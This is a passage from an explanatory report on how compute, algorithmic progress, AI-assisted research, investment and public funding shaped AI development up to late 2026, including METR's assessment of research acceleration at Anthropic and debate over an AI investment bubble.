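| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given | 25% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.5–64× | 38% |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading language models | 6× | 1–50× | 53% |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10× | 2–50× | 59% |
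| Scher's post | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× | 63–72% |

The ranges are so wide that the central figures deserve little weight on their own, but a simple comparison supports the estimates in the middle of the table. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI reckons the difference amounts to a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

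*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) makes the best recent case that scale dominates. It finds that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. That puts compute's share of the progress at about four-fifths, the same as in 2012–2018. However, some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. A good part of the progress in methods may therefore be private to particular companies and not show up in an industry-wide trend.

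### Changes that pay off only at large scale

The higher estimates imply oddly large gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers, and the differences between them look far smaller than that.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined where the efficiency gains came from. The researchers reversed the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Reversing most of the changes less than doubled the compute needed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older recurrent network, but the measured figure was 7.9.

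They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the recurrent network to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extended to the scale of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings.

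The contributions of computing power and better methods are hard to separate because some methods benefit more than others from added compute. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2017 and has since changed only its training budget, which has grown every year. Its methods would seem to get more efficient each year when compared with a recurrent network given the same compute, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they would show no improvement over the company's own 2017 design. Most studies would record the growing advantage over the recurrent network as algorithmic progress, even though it came entirely from the larger budget.

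The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the trends by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023. They also did not test better data or training after pretraining in their own experiments.

Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the rest. Developers now filter web text heavily and write or generate material for the tasks they care about. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. But researchers usually leave out the larger model's compute when they measure the smaller one's efficiency, so some of the gain they credit to better methods comes from computing power used on the larger model.

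### What Anthropic disclosed

All outside estimates are limited by a lack of data on how much compute the leading companies use. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed some of this information for Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

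If so, some of the strongest models of 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model. If public figures overstate the compute of recent models, studies that rely on those figures, including those above, will underestimate how efficient recent methods are.

The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification cited in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). It applies to most of the year's Claude models, but not necessarily all. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. The figure also covers only the training of released models, not the experiments that produced their methods. Kaplan is describing a single company, and its researchers get the credit if methods matter most.

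Still, he has seen numbers that outside researchers have not, and his account fits the public record fairly well. Test scores have kept rising quickly even though Grok 4's training run is still the largest known. Scale seems to have dominated up to 2018 and probably for some time after, but for 2025 and 2026 the evidence favours methods, at least at Anthropic.

backslashN drew an uncomfortable conclusion for arms-control-style agreements on AI. Many proposals rely on monitoring the few computing sites big enough to train a dangerous model, and that gets harder as the necessary amount of compute shrinks.

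### Better methods also take computing power to find

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his claim about methods, because researchers need compute to discover better ones. To test an idea, they train models with and without it and compare the results. Tests on small models take little compute, but many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, so researchers have to test the promising ideas again at larger scale. Some ideas are useless until large models exist; for example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

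A common way to model this treats the pace of progress in methods as

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling compute alone raises it by 37 per cent. The exponents are guesses, but they show how much the answer can change. In the example at the start of this section, compute directly produced 59 per cent of the progress. If compute also gets 45 per cent of the credit for better methods, its total share rises to nearly 80 per cent.

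The forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute also drives progress in methods, so a slowdown in spending slows that progress too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Compute and staff numbers both grew quickly while methods were improving, and nobody has observed what happens to methods when compute stops growing.

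### How much of the research does AI do?

The labour in that formula no longer has to be human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they got about four times as much done with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

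Neither figure shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR, a group that tests AI models and their developers' safety claims, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

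The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

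METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

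Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger increase in the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold and methods improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 900-fold in a year, as much as it previously grew in two. If compute still grew only fivefold, methods would have to improve 180-fold, which is 2.9 times as many doublings as before.

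Cotra estimates that progress in methods must speed up two- to threefold. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and AI increases only the labour, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but hers comes from a simple formula and theirs from impressions of their own work.

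Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. Using the exponents above, if labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 per cent of the speed-up. When this is applied to METR's 80 per cent, AI's share falls to 44 per cent. Both could be right, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, while Tadepalli is writing about research compute. However, he bases his figure on what Anthropic would have an incentive to do rather than on its accounts.

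### Is it just reinforcement learning?

Another explanation does not assume that AI helped. When reasoning models first appeared, reinforcement learning used only a small part of the training budget. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the compute, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9 per cent to the total. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and further growth is expensive. Progress should therefore speed up for a while and then slow down.

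*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from before the Anthropic assessment, predicted this. The length of tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and the post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, added that the Epoch Capabilities Index began accelerating at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up researchers much.

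This explains the acceleration in 2024 well. It explains the one METR measured less well, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and already includes the first year of reasoning models. The later doubling came on top of that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also had data on how much compute Anthropic was using for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still be inflating the figures in another way, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and METR itself limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. A clear slowdown in 2027 would strongly support the reinforcement-learning explanation.

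If AI is already speeding up the search for better methods, I. J. Good's old question of whether machines could keep improving themselves becomes practical. That question is also behind recent calls to slow AI development. Economists now approach it by asking how much more efficient methods become each time the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, AI systems that do the research could in principle keep speeding themselves up without extra compute, but if it less than doubles, the speedup fades. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall both above and below that threshold.

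Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to expect the lower end, because they imply that much of the past progress credited to research effort came from larger training runs. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, along with other material.

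## How did companies and investors respond?

The first companies to respond to AlexNet tried to hire the people who had made it. In December 2012, two months after the contest, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever auctioned their company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no other staff. Cade Metz describes the auction in *Genius Makers* (2021). The Chinese company Baidu had offered $12 million, and Hinton guessed that others might pay more. He invited Google, Microsoft and DeepMind to bid by email during the field's main conference, at a casino hotel on Lake Tahoe. DeepMind, then a start-up that could offer only its own shares, dropped out early, and Microsoft left at $22 million. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, although Baidu might well have bid again.

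Baidu announced a deep-learning institute in January 2013. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, who had helped run the 2009 tests of neural networks on graphics cards, to lead its research. It also planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new laboratory in Silicon Valley. Facebook hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to start its AI laboratory. A month later Google bought DeepMind, which had no product but had just shown a program learning to play Atari games. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

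These buyers already ran search engines, speech services, photo collections and advertising systems with hundreds of millions of users, so a model with a lower error rate was worth money as soon as they could install it.

### Microsoft's bet on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. In March they set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's best-known language model at the time was GPT-2, which had no obvious commercial use. Microsoft then built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. In January 2023, eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion.

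Much of this money came as computing power. The news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant part of the $10 billion consisted of cloud computing and that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the total by then. The 2019 agreement had also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, so even the cash tended to return to Microsoft. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to press reports of its accounts discussed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors.

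When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's stake in it was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had committed. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free trial. Software developers had been able to rent similar models for months, but OpenAI had trained this one to hold a conversation and put it on an open web page. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. OpenAI counted 100 million users a week in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, it put the number across all its products at 1.2 billion.

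AI companies' revenue then grew quickly. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had hardly any revenue in 2022, according to The Information. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion that August, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). A year later it was above $40 billion, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). They could find very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that had even doubled it in a year.

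At first, nearly all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, and most of its revenue comes from charging by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That became the better business once models could do long programming tasks, which use many tokens. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by November its president was telling reporters that businesses brought in most of its revenue.

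### What the investment totals count

Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index has the longest consistent record of private money going into AI, using data from the research firm Quid. The record combines private investment such as venture capital, purchases of minority stakes, mergers and acquisitions, and public share offerings. It leaves out what companies spend on their own laboratories and data centres. The best guide to that spending is capital expenditure, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the largest cloud companies, though the 2026 figure must still be partly a forecast.

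| Year | Corporate investment in AI, Stanford HAI ($bn) | Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, Vanguard ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 14.6 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | |
| 2016 | 33.8 | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 97 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 131 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 159 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 241 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 416 |
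| 2026 | | 777 |

Corporate investment rose fortyfold in twelve years, but unevenly. It more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release and while interest rates were very low. It then fell by 44 per cent over the next two years, and was still falling in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. The cloud companies' capital expenditure also dipped in 2023, yet Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year. This suggests that the cloud companies first paid for AI chips by cutting other purchases, and increased their total budgets only from 2024.

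Only part of the $581.7 billion for 2025 was new money for AI development. Mergers and acquisitions made up $214 billion, which goes mostly to the acquired companies' previous owners. Private investment was $345 billion, and about half of that went to companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Much of the private investment came from a few large deals. Twenty-eight were worth more than $1 billion each, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone made up nearly 12 per cent of private investment. American companies received $286 billion, 23 times as much as Chinese ones, although these figures leave out state-backed funds.

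Funding rounds since then have been larger still, and Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) gives the figures for two of the largest private rounds of 2026. Anthropic then went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

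| Date | Company | Raised | Value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $300bn |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (public offering) | $81.3bn | about $1.5tn |

The three 2026 sales in this table raised $268 billion, more than all the corporate investment in AI that Stanford HAI counted for 2024.

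Capital expenditure is bigger still. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026, a rise of 106 per cent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about three-quarters of the big five American companies' spending went on AI equipment and the rest on ordinary cloud services. Forecasters have kept underestimating total capital spending. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

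### Research, data centres and customers

Adding the investment totals to the capital expenditure would count some of the same dollars twice. For example, an investor buys shares in Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon or Google, and the rent helps pay for a data centre that the landlord has already built. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Nearly all the money is therefore due before the first customer arrives, which is why companies with large existing profits did most of the building.

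Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023, and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its staff cost $1.7 billion that quarter, less than a fifth as much, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

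Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers. Most of the rest went to training and experiments, which earn nothing until a new model comes out. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so running Claude for paying customers cost at most 18 cents in computing for every dollar they paid.

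No comparable breakdown exists for the whole industry. Google has said about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips and sells access to Google's own models. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. A data centre can switch between training models and serving customers from one week to the next, so nobody can neatly divide a trillion dollars of construction between the two uses.

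### How results turn into money and back

Better results attract customers and investors, whose money buys the computing power that helps produce even better results. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its annualised revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Investors valued the company at more than five times as much in May 2026 as in September 2025. Anthropic used the money and the prospect of more revenue to sign contracts for more computing power, then trained stronger models with it.

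Scaling laws made the first large investments easier to justify. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a successful model would bring in $300 million. At a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected return is $90 million, which is less than the cost. If small test runs show that the large one will almost certainly reach the predicted loss, and the chance of success rises to 90 per cent, the expected return is $270 million. Companies could also invest in stages. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI after GPT-2 and about ten times as much after GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

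Scaling laws addressed only part of the risk of investing in AI, because nobody had a formula for what customers would pay for a model with a lower loss. They explain the investments of 2019 to 2023 better than current ones, since much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and better methods, and companies now sign contracts lasting many years instead of paying for one training run at a time.

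Competition also takes money out of the loop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI cut prices on two of its newest models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones. It also covers the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. The lower prices and free access benefit users rather than the people who financed the models.

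An AI laboratory can't easily stop spending on research, even though serving its present customers is profitable, because it could lose those customers to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that improves AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Suppliers have started to finance their customers. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, which rents a lot of computing power from Amazon. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal. Such deals let the builders move faster, but they make sales figures a less reliable sign of demand,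 and trouble at one company would quickly spread to others.

### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a period in which investors pay far more for something than its future profits can justify. The best-known calculation behind the charge that AI is a bubble comes from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. In mid-2024 he took Nvidia's sales of about $150 billion a year, doubled them to cover buildings, power and other equipment for the chips, and doubled them again so that the companies using the computers could earn a normal margin. He concluded that AI needed to earn $600 billion a year in revenue. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares this with actual AI revenue of roughly $50 billion to $100 billion.

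Both sides of that comparison have grown. If three-quarters of Vanguard's $777 billion for 2026 goes to AI, Cahn's method requires nearly $1.2 trillion in revenue. That is too harsh, because chips earn money for several years and many of this year's are not yet running. Spreading each year's spending over five years lowers the 2026 requirement to about $500 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, or about a fifth of the lower requirement. Other companies also sell AI, and Google and Meta gain some revenue from better advertising. Even so, revenue has to keep growing very fast for the spending to pay off.

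The cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses produce before any investment. Capital expenditure was growing 70 per cent a year and cash flow 23 per cent, so as of June 2026 spending was on course to overtake cash flow in the third quarter. A year later, at those rates, it would be nearly 40 per cent higher than cash flow. Amazon was already spending almost all of its operating cash flow. In the twelve months to March it had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow had risen 30 per cent.

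To fill the gap, these companies are turning to debt, new shares and leases (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five are still profitable and all but Oracle have large reserves, so they could cut their spending and survive, but their suppliers would suffer more.

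OpenAI is the most exposed of the large companies. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, about 50 per cent more than in the second, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Landymore's later article, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the loss at $13.5 billion. The lower figure is probably adjusted, since *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) refers to adjusted losses. Growth then stopped after a disappointing launch for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, with annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

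Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on the other side. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) cites the company's first operating profit, $974 million in the second quarter, and cash reserves larger than those of any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its net losses of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year came mostly from an accounting rule about notes that become more valuable when the company does.

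Anthropic slipped back to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. Computing took 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than a long contract, and booked $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

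Those who doubt there is a bubble also argue that demand exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that companies could not get enough computing power to meet demand despite record spending, and Epoch AI found that the price of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30 per cent in 2026. That price should fall in an overbuilt industry. OpenAI and Anthropic projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027, which The Information called optimistic, but they passed that rate a year early. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) adds that Epoch AI's two trend lines may never cross if the new data centres bring in cash. Microsoft's AI business was already earning $37 billion a year, up 123 per cent.

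This makes a repeat of the expert-systems collapse less likely. Expert-systems customers gave up on the software, whereas the customers Anthropic had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later. But customers who pay by the token can cut back within days, while Anthropic's obligations are fixed. It has committed about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it to computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third, it would exceed $300 billion a year by late 2027 and Anthropic could afford the commitments. But growth had already slowed from 144 per cent the quarter before, and Williams thinks demand for Anthropic's products could be close to saturation.

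The evidence fits an industry with real customers but very little room for disappointing results. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). To justify that valuation at a fairly generous 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $70 billion, slightly more than its entire annualised revenue when it listed.

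## How did public funding and university research change?

Governments also raised their spending on AI, but far more slowly than companies did. US federal agencies put an estimated $4.2 billion into AI research and development in 2025, about 15 times what they spent in 1988, during the expert-systems boom, or five to six times as much after adjusting for inflation. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025. Universities had sustained neural network research on small public grants and produced AlexNet, but by 2025 they trained hardly any of the leading models.

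### China's plan and AlphaGo

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's targets for the size of the core AI industry, which were more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion, or about $150 billion, by 2030. Most of that industry was private, and the targets were not a government budget.

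The State Council argued that AI had become a focus of international competition and that China's economy needed a new source of growth. It also expected AI to help with an ageing population and with "social stability". The council listed deep learning first among the field's new features. It described China as a world leader in speech and image recognition but admitted that the country lacked high-end chips and major original theoretical results.

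DeepMind's AlphaGo is often credited with prompting the plan. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, calls AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 a turning point. He reports that two professors who advised on the plan described it as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The evidence for this is thin, because Ding relied on a New York Times article, and Quartz, which drew on the Times's reporting, noted that the newspaper did not name the professors.

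Chinese officials were also planning for AI before the match, though AlphaGo's win probably made it a higher priority in Beijing. A three-year AI plan came out in May 2016, but CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that it carried out a 2015 State Council policy. AI was not among the 15 science "megaprojects" that the government announced in July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat. It joined the list only in February 2017, the same month China's economic planners said they would fund a national deep-learning laboratory at Baidu.

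Nobody has a good total for what the Chinese state has spent on AI. Private investment in Chinese AI was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) warns that this figure leaves out government guidance funds, through which the state invests in companies. These funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, but AI's share is unknown.

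### American and European programmes

The Pentagon's research agency pointed to the weaknesses of machine learning to justify its spending. When DARPA (2018) announced "AI Next", a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years, it said that current systems needed large amounts of good data, did not adapt to changing conditions and could not explain their results. More than 20 programmes would work towards machines that understand context. Only part of the $2 billion was new money, because the total included existing programmes. Companies have since made models much more adaptable, mainly by scaling up the kind of machine learning that DARPA wanted to move beyond, though explaining a model's results is still hard.

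The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, began setting up AI research institutes in 2020. In 2023 it announced $140 million for seven of them, or $20 million each. In July 2025 it added $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. A typical institute spreads its money over five years, so it has about $4 million a year for everything, including salaries, which is less than the cost of training GPT-3 once in 2020 (at least $5 million).

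NSF's other answer was the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. NSF said many researchers and teachers lacked the tools to study basic questions about AI. The pilot began in January 2024 and had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, when NSF made it a lasting programme. The award for running it is modest, at $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). A separate $100 million NSF programme will pay for state and regional computing hubs. Much of the resource comes from more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026), so academics partly depend on the companies they have fallen behind.

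European governments also worried about falling behind. In April 2018 the European Commission promised €1.5 billion for AI research over three years. It cited greater computing power, more data and better algorithms, and noted that private investment in AI was several times higher in North America. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion, most of it from private investors, with €20 billion for a few very large computing sites.

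British policy was less steady. The government committed £300 million in 2023 to a national AI Research Resource. The new government that took office in 2024 shelved £1.3 billion of further computing projects, then revived much of the spending a year later. The resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Their combined peak speed is equal to that of roughly 17,000 older A100 chips, fewer than the 24,000 or so A100s that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 three years earlier.

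### The budgets for 2026

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the most complete figures for American federal spending on AI. Its table combines each agency's dedicated AI research with the AI work in its other computing programmes.

| Federal AI research and development ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
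| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 408 | 560 | 449 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| Others | 1,086 | 1,152 | 867 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

A medical agency has the largest share of the federal AI research budget, and much of that share is for managing and analysing health data. Very little of the budget could pay for training large models. Anthropic alone spent around $6 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing that did not serve customers, more than the whole federal AI research budget for the year before.

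The apparent one-third cut in 2026 reflects only the White House's budget request. That request would have cut NSF's overall budget by 56.9 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, but Tech Policy Press reports that NSF received about $8.8 billion in 2026, the same as in 2025. Actual AI spending in 2026 was therefore probably closer to the 2025 level, if the money reached researchers. At a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants.

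The totals also depend on how agencies count AI spending. In its budget papers, NSF puts its AI spending at $636 million in 2024 and its 2026 request at $655 million. That is a small rise, whereas the council's figures show a steep fall.

The administration has favoured AI while requesting less money for science overall. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science at the same hearing. The money is to come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. The pledge gives a budget to the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to use AI in government research. The Department of Energy, which leads much of that work, justifies it by citing recent advances in AI "driven by the computing revolution underway". According to the Institute for Progress, the department had awarded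 $320 million and offered another $294 million, mostly from its regular funds.

The government is seeking larger sums for its own computers. FedScoop reports a 2027 request of $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the Department of Energy. According to Defence Blog, the Pentagon wants $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, all of which depends on a separate spending bill.

### How leading research moved into companies

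A university group can still afford two gaming cards, which were enough for AlexNet, but a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after 2012, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their participation in the main AI conferences, while other universities lost ground to them. They attributed this to a "compute divide".

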